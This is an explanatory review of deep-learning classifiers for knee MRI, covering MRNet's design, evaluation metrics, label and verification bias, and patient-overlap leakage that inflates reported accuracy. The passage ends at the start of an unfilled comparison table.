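# Deep-learning interpretation of musculoskeletal MRI: reliability, shortcut learning and clinician oversight

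## What does a deep-learning system do when it reads a joint MRI?

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and pulses of radio waves to make pictures of the inside of the body. It is the main imaging test for injuries to the soft parts of a joint, such as ligaments, tendons and cartilage, which hardly show on an ordinary X-ray. The knee is the joint doctors most often examine with MRI, usually to find out whether the patient has torn the anterior cruciate ligament (ACL), a stabilising ligament that often tears in sport, or a meniscus, one of the two cartilage pads between the thigh bone and the shin bone. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, goes through the pictures, often more than a hundred, and writes a report.

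Over roughly the past decade, researchers have built deep-learning systems that answer some of the same questions from the same pictures. Deep learning is a kind of machine learning in which a training program adjusts the numbers inside a many-layered network until the network's outputs match the answers that people have attached to a set of examples. Most systems for joint MRI are classifiers. A knee classifier, for example, takes the images of one knee and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each injury on a fixed list. A cut-off then turns each number into a yes or a no.

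### What a knee examination contains

An examination is all the images from one visit to the scanner. The scanner runs several sequences, each using settings that produce one type of image contrast. Each sequence produces a stack of parallel slices in one plane. Sagittal slices show the knee from the side, coronal slices from the front, and axial slices cut across the leg. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–SSR Practice Parameter for the Performance and Interpretation of Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, revised in 2025, calls for sagittal and coronal slices no more than 4 mm thick, because thicker ones can hide a small meniscal tear.

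The magnet lines up the hydrogen nuclei in water and fat, a radio pulse tips them over, and the scanner records the faint signal they give off as they settle back. They settle at different speeds in different tissues, and two timing settings determine which of these differences show up as contrast in the image. The repetition time (TR) is the gap between pulses, and the echo time (TE) is the wait before recording. A short TR and short TE give a T1-weighted image, in which fat is bright and fluid is dark. A long TR and long TE give a T2-weighted image, in which fluid is bright. A long TR with a short TE gives a proton-density image, whose brightness mostly reflects how much hydrogen the tissue holds. Fat is bright on many of these images too, so radiographers often add fat suppression, which removes the signal from fat so that fluid and swollen bone marrow stand out. *MR-Imaging in Osteoarthritis*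 describes a European protocol with fat-suppressed proton-density images in all three planes and one T1-weighted sequence.

A healthy meniscus appears as an evenly dark triangle and a healthy ligament as a dark band. *ESR essentials*, a set of recommendations for general radiologists (Parkar and Adriaensen, 2024), describes a meniscal tear as a bright line through the triangle, and a ligament tear as raised signal, thickening, thinning or a break in the fibres. But brightness does not always mean a tear. A normal ACL looks striped, which an inexperienced reader can mistake for a partial tear, and an ageing ligament can turn bright in the middle (mucoid degeneration) without being torn. An image with too few pixels can also show a false line across a meniscus.

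### Why two sites' images of the same knee differ

Scanners differ most obviously in field strength, the strength of the magnet measured in tesla (T). Most clinical machines are 1.5 T or 3 T. A stronger magnet gives more signal, which the operator can use for finer detail or a shorter scan, but it also worsens some distortions, including those around metal implants. Fat suppression is difficult on weak magnets, so operators have to use a different technique for it.

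The protocol, meaning the sequences, planes and settings that a site uses, varies at least as much. The American College of Radiology expects the choice of sequences to depend on local preference, equipment and software. Mead, Cross and colleagues (2024) note in *MRI deep learning models for assisted diagnosis of knee pathologies* that some sites add thin oblique slices when the referring doctor suspects an ACL injury. The table shows protocols from two kneecap studies, both for 1.5 T scanners. The first is from *Patella-patellar tendon angle in relation to the medial patellar plica syndrome* and the second is from *Using the Blackburne-Peel index to measure the patellar height*.

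| Plane | GE scanner | Siemens scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Sagittal | Proton density, 3.5 mm slices, TE 40 ms; fat-suppressed T2, 3.5 mm, TE 41 ms | T1, 3 mm slices, TE 9.7 ms; fat-suppressed proton density, 3 mm, TE 38 ms |
| Coronal | T1, 3.5 mm, TE 6 ms; fat-suppressed T2, 3.5 mm, TE 63 ms | Fat-suppressed proton density, 4 mm, TE 20 ms |
| Axial | Fat-suppressed T2, 3 mm, TE 38 ms | Fat-suppressed proton density, 3 mm, TE 30 ms |

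Only the second site has a sagittal T1 sequence, and only the first has a coronal one. The sequence names are also unreliable, because the first site's axial "T2" images and the second site's sagittal "proton density" images have the same echo time, 38 ms.

MRI brightness also has no fixed scale, unlike CT, where water is set to zero. Carass, Greenman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Image harmonization improves consistency of intra-rater delineations of MS lesions*, a study of brain scans, that images of nominally the same contrast differ in intensity between scanners, and between sessions on one scanner. Multiplying every pixel by a constant does not correct this, because scanner settings affect intensity in a non-linear way, as *Tissue-Based MRI Intensity Standardization* notes, again for the brain. A radiologist adjusts to these differences with little trouble, but a classifier works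 on the pixel values themselves, and differences between sites can lead it to rely on the look of a scanner instead of the injury.

### From a stack of slices to a probability

MRNet, a classifier from Stanford University, is a convenient example because its developers described every step and later researchers have heavily reused its design and data. Bien, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Deep-learning-assisted diagnosis for knee magnetic resonance imaging*, took the sagittal T2, coronal T1 and axial proton density sequences from each examination. (The Siemens site in the table could supply only the last.) For each knee, they asked whether anything was abnormal, whether the ACL was torn and whether a meniscus was torn.

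Software first makes the images comparable by scaling every slice to 256 × 256 pixels and then standardising the intensities. It learns a typical distribution of brightness for each sequence from the training examinations, and stretches or compresses the values of every new examination to fit. A given pixel value should then represent roughly the same tissue in every knee. This removes much of the difference in scale, but it cannot turn a T1 image into a proton-density image, because the two contain different information.

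Next, each slice goes separately through a convolutional neural network. A convolution places a small grid of weights over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products, and moves on to the next patch. The sums form a new image, called a feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembled the pattern in the weights. Further layers repeat the operation on the feature maps. Early layers respond to edges and lines, and later ones to larger structures. MRNet uses an older network design called AlexNet, which ends with 256 feature maps of 7 × 7 values for each slice. Averaging each map leaves 256 numbers per slice.

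The number of slices varies (from 17 to 61 in the Stanford data), but the last layer needs an input of fixed size. MRNet gets there by max-pooling. Write $h_{ik}$ for the value of feature $k$ in slice $i$, and $s$ for the number of slices. The pooled vector $z$ then has the entries

$$z_k = \max_{1 \le i \le s} h_{ik}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 256.$$

The system keeps each feature's highest value from anywhere in the stack. If a feature responds to a break in the ligament's fibres with a value of 3 on two slices and 0 on the other 28, its maximum is 3, while its average would be 0.2, so a maximum suits an injury that appears on only a few slices. However, the vector $z$ does not record which slice a value came from, and two of its entries may come from opposite sides of the knee.

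The final layer multiplies each pooled feature by a weight, adds a constant $b$, and passes the sum through the logistic function:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_{256} z_{256} + b)}}.$$

A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

That is the output for one plane. Bien and colleagues trained a separate network for each plane and each question, nine in all, and combined the three planes with a logistic regression, a small model with one weight per plane:

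$$P = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 p_{\text{sagittal}} + \beta_2 p_{\text{coronal}} + \beta_3 p_{\text{axial}}).$$

MRNet reduces each plane to a single number before combining them, so a faint sign in one plane cannot reinforce a faint sign in another in any detailed way. The model in *A comparative analysis of sagittal, coronal, and axial magnetic resonance imaging planes* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) instead joins the planes' feature vectors and makes one prediction from the combined vector. Coronal images carried the most weight for ACL tears in MRNet's regression, but the coronal plane alone did worst in the later model, which was developed on the same Stanford data. A plane's usefulness evidently depends on the network as well as on the anatomy.

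The last step is to apply a threshold, above which the system reports an injury. Both groups set it at about 0.5. Another common choice is the cut-off that maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one (both defined below). Vuskov, Hermans and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies*, used this cut-off for a classifier that covers 23 conditions. Youden's J gives equal weight to the rate of missed injuries and the rate of false alarms, which not every clinic would choose to do.

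Training sets all the weights. The program compares its output for a labelled examination with the label, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. For MRNet, the program also rotated, moved and mirrored the images at random so that the network could not depend on the exact position of the knee. Because Bien and colleagues had only 1,130 training examinations, they started with the weights of a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million everyday photographs, rather than with random weights. Those weights were useful because edges and lines look much the same in photographs and knee images. The researchers saved the model after each pass through the training data and kept the version with the lowest error on a tuning set, a separate group of cases used to choose between versions.

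### Other designs, and other tasks

*Federated knee injury diagnosis using few shot learning* describes a simpler variant that scores each slice separately and takes the highest score as the result for the stack. A single misleading slice can then cause a false alarm. If each of 30 slices of a healthy knee had an independent 1% chance of a high score, 26% of healthy knees would cause a false alarm. Neighbouring slices resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 1%.

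Three-dimensional networks use weights that span neighbouring slices as well as neighbouring pixels, and can therefore follow a ligament from one slice to the next. In knee MRI the third dimension is coarse. On the Siemens protocol above, a sagittal T1 image has pixels of 0.5 mm and slices of 3 mm, so a block of 3 × 3 × 3 values covers 1.5 mm within the slice and 9 mm across slices. That may be one reason why the extra computation has brought less than one might expect: Mercurio, Denami and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models to Detect Anterior Cruciate Ligament Injury on MRI*, a review of 23 articles, found several studies with no clear difference in accuracy between 2D and 3D networks. (A 3D network is not the same thing as 3D MRI, in which the scanner acquires the whole knee as one block of very thin slices. Either is possible without the other.)

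Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, replace the fixed maximum with a learned way of combining slices. Each slice becomes a token, a list of numbers with a marker for its position in the stack. The transformer then updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. This preserves information about which slice a sign came from and lets the network combine signs from separate slices. Vuskov and colleagues combined all three ideas. A network pretrained on photographs encodes each slice, small 3D blocks add information from neighboring slices, and a transformer merges the tokens. The 3D blocks output zero at the start of training, so the encoder initially behaves exactly like the pretrained 2D network and gradually learns to use information from adjacent slices.

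Foundation models change the training more than the architecture. Labelling takes a lot of work because someone has to read the scans or their reports, but hospitals hold many images that nobody has labelled for research. Developers therefore hide parts of these images and train a network to fill them in. *A generalizable large-scale foundation model for musculoskeletal radiographs* (2026) did this with about 1.3 million X-ray images from one hospital in Seoul. When the researchers covered a bone tumour completely, the network filled the gap with normal-looking bone, which suggests that it had learned what a typical skeleton looks like. *KneePreM* (2026) applies the same principle to 3D knee MRI, and *OrthoDiffusion* (2026) is another attempt at a general model for musculoskeletal MRI. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the network for a particular injury on a smaller set of images,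 which must still be labelled correctly.

Some researchers have skipped the specialised classifier. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for general-purpose AI agents, includes knee examinations from the Stanford data. The agent has to display the slices itself and answer yes or no for an ACL tear and a meniscal tear. *MeniOmni* (2026) reports that medical language models which accept images process the depth of a 3D scan poorly and often describe findings that are not there. Its examples, LLaVA-Med and RadFM, are several years old, so this may not be true of the newest general models.

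Deep learning has two other uses in joint MRI, segmentation and image reconstruction, that are easy to confuse with classification. Segmentation labels each small element of the image, such as "ACL" or "bone", to produce a shape that can be measured. For example, *Automated ACL Footprint Identification Using 3D Deep Learning* (2026) aims to find the patch of thigh bone where the ligament attaches, so that a surgeon can place the replacement there. This is a separate task from detecting a tear. Image reconstruction happens earlier, inside or next to the scanner, and turns the raw radio signals into pictures. A learned version can do this from fewer measurements, which shortens the scan. Reconstruction gives no diagnosis, but it alters the images that a classifier later receives.

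### How to measure whether the answers are right

Scoring a system requires a reference standard, the diagnosis that the testers treat as correct. Each examination falls into one of four groups: a true positive (the system reports a tear and there is one), a false positive, a true negative or a false negative. Sensitivity is the share of injured knees that the system calls injured, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of uninjured knees that it calls uninjured, TN / (TN + FP). Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity or leaves it unchanged, and lowers specificity or leaves it unchanged. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor guide when injuries are rare. If 15% of knees have a tear, a program that always answers "no tear" is 85% accurate.

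The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen injured knee scores higher than a randomly chosen uninjured one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two injured knees score 0.9 and 0.4, and three uninjured knees score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the injured knee scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gave every injured knee 0.02 and every uninjured knee 0.01 would have a perfect AUC but miss every injury at a threshold of 0.5.

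A doctor with a result on the screen needs to know something else: given that the system reports a tear, how likely is a tear? This is the positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP). It depends on prevalence, the share $\pi$ of examinations that really contain the injury:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}.$$

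Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 150 of 1,000 knees examined have a tear. The system detects 135 of the tears and raises false alarms on 85 of the 850 intact knees, so 61% of its 220 alarms are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 knees have a tear, it raises 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. The negative predictive value, the share of "no tear" results that are correct, falls from 98% to 90%.

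| Tears per 1,000 examinations | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | "No tear" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 47 | 95 | 33% | 99% |
| 114 | 103 | 89 | 54% | 99% |
| 150 | 135 | 85 | 61% | 98% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |

The first two rows use real shares from examinations that Vuskov and colleagues collected in Germany. ACL tears were present in 5.2% of those from a private practice in Cologne and 11.4% of those from a university hospital in Aachen. With the same sensitivity and specificity at both sites, one alarm in three would be correct in Cologne and just over half in Aachen. Test sets can differ even more from practice. Bien and colleagues tested their system internally on 120 unseen examinations from the same hospital, chosen to include at least 50 cases of each finding. As a result, 48% of them had an ACL tear, compared with 18% of the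 training set. Choosing examinations this way is sensible for measuring sensitivity with few cases, but a predictive value from such a set is a poor guide to an ordinary clinic.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the injury is present, so that about 70% of the knees it puts at 0.7 have the injury. Training can deliberately upset this. Bien and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to how common its class was, because tears were the minority and a network could otherwise score well by mostly predicting "no". But a network that fitted such weighted data perfectly would give 0.5 for a knee whose real chance of an ACL tear was 18%. A later step, such as the regression that combines the planes, can correct the probabilities, at least for the site that supplied the data. A different share of tears at a new site upsets the calibration again. Calibration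 matters most when the clinician sees the number, as readers in the Stanford study did (such as "0.98 ACL tear"), and less when the system shows only a yes or a no.

The right balance between missed tears and false alarms depends on how each affects the patient. Surgeons use knee MRI both to decide whom to operate on and to rule out injuries that would need surgery, so if a tear is missed on the scan, doctors may stop looking for one. Someone with an undetected ACL tear may return to sport on an unstable knee and damage the menisci and cartilage as well. A loose meniscal flap that locks the joint wears away the cartilage, and Parkar and Adriaensen link missed and untreated tears of the meniscal root, where the meniscus attaches to the shin bone, to worse outcomes. A false alarm can lead to a needless referral, weeks away from sport or work, or, at worst, an arthroscopy, an operation in which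 the surgeon inspects the joint through a small camera.

Surgeons can catch some of these errors by examining the knee, since a stable knee gives them reason to doubt a reported ACL tear. Meniscal findings are harder to check by hand. European consensus uses "tear" only when the patient's history includes a sufficient injury, and "lesion" otherwise. Most classifiers receive the images without the history needed to make this distinction.

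## How are the correct answers and the test cases chosen?

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC all compare a system's answers with a reference standard. If the reference standard is wrong about a knee, the system is marked correct only if it makes the same mistake. The scores also depend on which knees the developers put in the test, and on whether the training data included the same patients.

### Where the labels come from

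Of the 54 knee-MRI studies that Mead and colleagues reviewed, 20 took their labels from existing reports, annotations or datasets, 15 relied on the opinion of a radiologist or other clinician, 6 used surgical findings, 3 combined sources, and 10 named no reference standard.

Routine radiology reports are the easiest source of correct answers because hospitals already have them, and the free text only has to be turned into a yes or no for each injury. Vuskov and colleagues had four medical students do this for their 23 conditions, checking the images when they needed to. Language models now do the same job faster. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o extracted findings from X-ray reports on the collarbone, elbow and thumb with 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy, but it flagged only some of the findings that human readers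 had marked as uncertain. That matters for knees too, because a phrase such as "possible partial tear" doesn't fit a yes-or-no label.

Even a perfectly extracted label can be wrong if the report is incomplete. *Information Extraction from Lumbar Spine MRI Radiology Reports Using GPT4* separates extraction errors from gaps in the reports, using spine scans from 230 people with chronic back pain. GPT-4 extracted findings from the reports almost as well as a human would, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines the share of findings it caught with the share of its findings that were right, and 1 is perfect). But when an expert radiologist scored the images in full detail, agreement with the reports was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The reports left out 64% of the cases of one type of narrowing around the nerves. Radiologists write for the doctor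 who ordered the scan and may leave out findings that would not change the treatment, which are then labelled "absent" in a training set.

A single radiologist who labels images specifically for a study can follow a fixed list, which prevents most omissions but not errors of judgement. Giammanco, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Meniscus Pathology*, cite radiologist accuracies of 77.5% for the medial (inner) meniscus and 85.8% for the lateral (outer) meniscus, checked against arthroscopy. A network trained on one radiologist's labels also learns that radiologist's habits, such as how far a bright line must extend before they call it a tear.

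Several experts can outvote one reader's slip. If three readers each misjudge 10% of knees, independently of each other, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Bien and colleagues labelled their internal test examinations by a majority vote of three musculoskeletal radiologists. Real errors are not independent, though. If a tear does not show on the images, all three readers will miss it and the vote will be unanimous. Consensus is nevertheless the usual choice for the meniscus. Mohammadi, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis of knee meniscal injuries using artificial intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 28 studies, list it as the reference for 20 of them. (The count is approximate, because they file one Swiss study under consensus although its title names surgery as the reference.)

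Arthroscopy comes closest to the truth because the surgeon can see and probe the meniscus directly. It is still a human judgement, and surgeons rarely make it without knowing the MRI result. In *Analysis of Discordant Findings between 3T Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Arthroscopic Evaluation*, the three surgeons knew the MRI reports before they operated, which may explain some of the agreement between scan and surgery. Up to 80 days passed between the two, long enough for a knee to change. Surgeons can also miss tears. *Diagnostic accuracy of Magnetic Resonance Imaging in assessment of Meniscal and ACL* includes an image of a lateral meniscus that its authors consider torn. The surgeon did not recognise the tear a week later, so the study counted it as a false positive for MRI.

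### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose 200 of 1,000 knees have a tear, and the people who label them have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. They label 180 of the torn knees and 40 of the 800 intact knees as torn. A model that is never wrong would then report a tear in 180 of the 220 knees labeled torn, an apparent sensitivity of 82%, and no tear in 760 of the 780 knees labeled intact, an apparent specificity of 97%.

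The table compares this model with two that make errors. Both of these are exactly as good as the labellers.

| Model | True sensitivity and specificity | Score against the faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% and 100% | 82% and 97% |
| As good as the labellers, with independent errors | 90% and 95% | 75% and 93% |
| Wrong on the same knees as the labellers | 90% and 95% | 100% and 100% |

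When the test labels contain the labellers' errors, a model that copies those errors scores higher than one that makes none. This can easily happen because developers often take training and test labels from the same source. Random errors in the training labels tend to average out, as no pattern in the images predicts them, but systematic errors follow a pattern that the network can learn. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the labelling effort on the test set.

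Label errors also lower a model's apparent sensitivity more when the injury is rare. A perfect model's apparent sensitivity equals the positive predictive value of the labels, which falls as the injury becomes rarer. If the same labellers had labelled examinations from the private practice in Cologne, where 5.2% showed an ACL tear, a perfect model would appear to find only half of the tears.

### Which patients end up in the test

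Arthroscopy's second drawback as a reference standard is verification bias. Arthroscopic findings exist only for patients who have surgery, and the MRI result helps to decide who does.

Suppose radiologists read MRIs of 1,000 knees, 200 of which have a tear, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. They find 180 of the tears and report a tear in 80 intact knees. Surgeons then operate on 80% of the patients with a reported tear and 10% of the others. In the first group, they confirm 144 tears and find no tear in the other 64 knees. In the second group, they find 2 tears and 72 intact knees. A study of these 282 patients would put the radiologists' sensitivity at 144 out of 146, or 99%, and their specificity at 72 out of 136, or 53%. The study would leave out the other 18 missed tears because those patients didn't have surgery.

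A classifier under test has usually played no part in the decision to operate, but it uses the same images as the radiologist who did. Patients with a faint tear that both would miss seldom have surgery, so these tears are seldom included in the test set. The error is in the same direction, but its size depends on how often the classifier and the radiologist miss the same tears. *Age exerts differential effects on MRI misclassification*, a comparison of radiology reports with arthroscopy, acknowledges that its patients were probably a "surgically enriched population". A partial remedy is to include every examination from a given period, taking the correct answer from arthroscopy for patients who had it and from expert readings or follow-up for the rest. The test set then represents the clinic's patients better, but its labels are less reliable for some patients than for others.

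Developers also deliberately narrow the range of cases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Deep Learning Models on Knee MRIs* describes a common procedure in which two or more experts sort the images into torn and healthy, then discard the ambiguous ones. The cleaner labels help in training, but discarding ambiguous images from a test set removes the knees for which a second opinion would be most useful, and it raises the score because the remaining cases are easier. This difference in difficulty between the test cases and those in the clinic is called spectrum bias.

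Leaving partial ligament tears out of the test cases can raise a system's measured sensitivity. If a system finds 95% of complete ACL tears and 60% of partial ones, and a fifth of all tears are partial, its sensitivity is 88%. If the partial tears are left out, the same system's sensitivity is 95%. Alic, Zehir and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted accurate diagnosis of anterior cruciate ligament tears*, argue that earlier studies reached inflated accuracies by ignoring partial tears or counting them as intact. They included partial tears, with arthroscopy as the reference, and report 92.4% sensitivity. But they put partial and complete tears into a single class and give no separate results, so readers cannot tell from their data how large the inflation was. *Hierarchical Severity Staging of Anterior Cruciate Ligament Injuries using Deep Learning* (2020) is more informative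 because it treats intact, partially torn, fully torn and reconstructed ligaments as four grades.

Some studies also exclude patients with other knee injuries. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Meniscal Tears* covers only patients who had an arthroscopy, and leaves out those with a torn cruciate or lateral collateral ligament to study the meniscus in isolation. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that some meniscal tears that accompany an ACL tear are among those MRI detects worst. Results from a group without ligament tears may therefore overstate the accuracy to expect in a sports clinic. By contrast, Vuskov and colleagues sampled adult examinations at random from a hospital archive and applied no specific exclusion criteria.

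### Keeping the test patients apart

Developers divide their labelled examinations into training, tuning and test sets. They pick the model version and threshold that do best on the tuning set, so the score on that set overstates performance. They therefore need a test set that has influenced neither choice. Alic and colleagues used 70% of their data for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing.

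What the developers divide matters more than the percentages. A program could shuffle individual slices, whole examinations or whole patients.

Randomly dividing individual slices between the training and test sets is the worst option. If each of a knee's 30 slices has an 80% chance of going to training and a 20% chance of going to testing, a test slice from the middle of the stack has a 96% chance that at least one of its two immediate neighbours is in the training set. Neighbouring slices are only a few millimetres apart, so they show the same bone contours, the same cyst or patch of swelling and the same scanner noise. If the label applies to the whole knee, they also share a label, and the network can give the right answer by matching the slice to that knee without learning to recognise a tear. Even if someone assigned each patient's label by tossing a coin, a large network could score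 far above chance on this kind of test, but it would be right only half the time on new patients.

Classifiers that take a whole stack as one input, as MRNet does, cannot leak in this way. Splitting by examination can still cause a smaller leak, because patients who return for a follow-up scan or have the other knee examined may end up in both the training and test sets. The Stanford training set has 1,130 examinations from 1,088 patients, according to *A Systematic Study of Deep Learning Models and xAI Methods* (2025), and its creators kept all scans of each patient in the same set. Without that precaution, the overlap would be far greater in other collections. The 1,243 images in *Hierarchical Severity Staging of Anterior Cruciate Ligament Injuries using Deep Learning* came from 224 patients, more than five per person, and the researchers also divided them by patient.

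Splitting by patient closes these gaps if developers do it first. If they make rotated or mirrored copies of the images before the split, a copy can still end up in a different set from its original.

The number of patients also limits how precise a result can be, even when the split is sound. Alic and colleagues split by patient and tested on 242 slices from 32 people. They reported an accuracy of 91.5%, with a 95% interval of 89.5% to 93.1% from 100 repeated test runs. A model's answers for slices from the same knee tend to be right or wrong together, so 32 is a more realistic sample size than 242. With 32 independent cases, the margin would be about ten percentage points either way.

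### How much leakage adds

The best recent measurement comes from brain MRI. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used a public collection of 3,064 slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour. They divided the slices into five groups, trained a network on four and tested it on the fifth, and rotated until every slice had been tested once. They did this first with all of a patient's slices in the same group, and then with slices assigned individually, which put 224 of the 233 patients in more than one group. Group sizes, tumour mix and training settings were the same both times. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of slices classified correctly for each tumour type, averaged over the three types.

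| Network | Patients kept apart | Patients on both sides | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 (2.4 to 6.7) |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 (2.8 to 6.9) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.3) |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.3) |

The four-point gain in accuracy from the leak eliminated more than half of each network's errors. The leak also changed the scores more than the choice of network did, since the best and worst networks were only about two points apart when patients stayed separate. It made the probabilities look better too. For ResNet50, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3. The difference in accuracy persisted when Li and Oluwadare repeated the work with new random splits and new training runs for two of the networks.

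It is less clear which similarities between training and test slices affected the results. In a follow-up experiment, Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices fixed and varied only part of the training set, adding either other slices from the test patients or slices of the same tumour type from other people. The test patients' own slices helped more in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 5.9 points, but only one difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Slices from one patient share anatomy, tumour position and scanner settings, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these. A new patient's slices would share none of them with the training set, except perhaps the scanner settings. The effect may well differ in size in knees, where a tear often occupies only a few slices.

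Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues had already examined this danger for neurological diseases in 2021, in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*. Even so, the review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* found that about 31% of studies used image slices or patches, and that few of those using them in convolutional networks reported keeping all of each person's images on one side of the split.

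### Copies in public collections

Splitting by patient requires patient identifiers, which public collections often lose when people merge and re-upload the images. The same image can then appear several times under different file names. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) checked the most widely used public collection of brain-tumour MRI, which includes images from the data that Li and Oluwadare used. They found that 28.8% of its official test images had a near-identical copy in the training set. Among the test images that they could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from someone who was also in the training set. A second collection, which some researchers use as an independent dataset, shared 82.9% of its images with the first.

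Such copies can be hard to detect. A standard image fingerprint flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection that contained no copies, because all chest X-rays look alike at the fingerprint's level of detail. Vangala and colleagues therefore shrank each image and correlated the pixels directly.

They expected the copies to have inflated the scores, but removing the copies from the test set lowered balanced accuracy by only 0.9 points on average across nine networks. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) seems to contradict this. Asare screened the current release of the same collection and removed test images that had a near-copy in the training set or came from a patient known to be in it. Accuracy fell from about 95% to about 91%.

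The two results are compatible. Removing only the copies leaves in other slices from patients who appear in the training set, so the small change that Vangala and colleagues measured is little evidence of the effect of patient overlap. Asare's larger drop is partly due to a change in the mix of images. Nearly all the test images from one source (296 of 305) came from patients who were also in the training set, and the networks classified that source almost perfectly. Removing those images made the test harder for reasons unrelated to leakage. The matched comparison by Li and Oluwadare avoids this problem because every slice received a prediction under both conditions.

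### Using the test set to make choices

Test data can also leak through the developers' own decisions. Suppose a model assigns scores at random, so its sensitivity and specificity should add up to 100% at any threshold. If its developers try every threshold on a test set of 20 injured and 20 uninjured knees and report the one with the highest sum, that sum will be 117% on average. With 200 knees of each kind, it will still be 106%. Developers can avoid this by choosing the threshold on the tuning set and not changing it afterwards.

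Fitting more flexible choices on test data raises the score more. Asare trained a small model to combine the outputs of six networks. When he fitted it on tuning data, it reached 95.75% accuracy, barely above the best single network's 95.56%. When he fitted it on one part of the test set and scored it on another, it reached 97.5%. He never scored an image with a combination fitted on that image, and he kept copies of an image and images known to be from the same patient in the same part. But the combination had still adapted to the peculiarities of the test folder, so a hospital would not get that benefit.

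When researchers reuse public data, it is harder to check that they kept the test cases separate from the tuning cases. Stanford released the training and tuning sets of its knee collection and kept the test set hidden. Mohammadi and colleagues list a 2021 study of this collection with 1,130 training examinations, 120 test examinations and no reported tuning set. Those are the sizes of the two public sets, so the test cases were probably the ones Stanford released for tuning. If the developers also used those cases to choose their model, the reported accuracy is too high.

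### How reviewers grade these flaws

Mohammadi and colleagues graded the 28 meniscal studies they reviewed with PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of prediction models. It covers the participants, the predictors, the outcome (here, the reference standard) and the analysis, including sample size and protection against overfitting. The reviewers dropped the questions about predictors as irrelevant to images. They had little concern about participants and outcome in more than 70% of the studies, but high concern about the analysis in more than 60%. Overall, they rated about 70% of the studies as being at high risk of bias.

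A high rating means that a study's design could have distorted its result, not that the result is wrong. The favourable ratings also deserve some caution. The reviewers considered all 28 studies applicable to their question, yet 11 did not report what share of patients had an injury and 18 did not specify the type of meniscal damage. Six did not give the number of participants, so it is hard to check whether the researchers divided the data by patient.

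Giammanco and colleagues rated 18 studies much more favourably, 14 of which are also in the other review. They used a modified version of MINORS, a checklist originally designed for surgical studies, and the average score was 5.22 out of 6, which they describe as relatively high quality. The six items cover whether a paper states its aim, its inclusion criteria, its reference standard, the distribution of its data, its measure of performance and its model. They don't cover the quality of the reference standard or whether the same patients could appear in both the training and test sets. A study with severe leakage could therefore get full marks. The two teams also disagreed on some basic facts. For one 2021 study from China, Mohammadi and colleagues recorded expert consensus as the reference standard, while Giammanco and colleagues gave the study no point for having one.

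## How accurate are these systems, and does the accuracy hold at other hospitals?

Most published classifiers do well on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. The AUC is typically around 0.9 or higher for ACL tears and tends to be lower for meniscal tears. Results at other hospitals vary much more. Some systems lose almost no accuracy, while others score a knee without a tear above a knee with one nearly twice as often as they did at the original hospital. Some of the best external results come from systems that their developers had first retrained on examples from the new hospital, so a buyer cannot use those results to predict how a system will perform without retraining.

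### MRNet at Stanford and in Croatia

MRNet is now a historical baseline, but its developers tested it more openly than many later groups did. Bien and colleagues used 1,370 examinations from Stanford's archive for 2001 to 2012. All were done on GE scanners, 57% at 3 T and the rest at 1.5 T. On the 120 internal test examinations, MRNet reached an AUC of 0.965 for ACL tears (95% interval 0.938 to 0.993), 0.937 for any abnormality and 0.847 for meniscal tears (0.780 to 0.914).

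Seven general radiologists read the same 120 examinations without help from the system. The table compares their average with MRNet at a threshold of 0.5.

| Finding | MRNet: sensitivity, specificity | Radiologists: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
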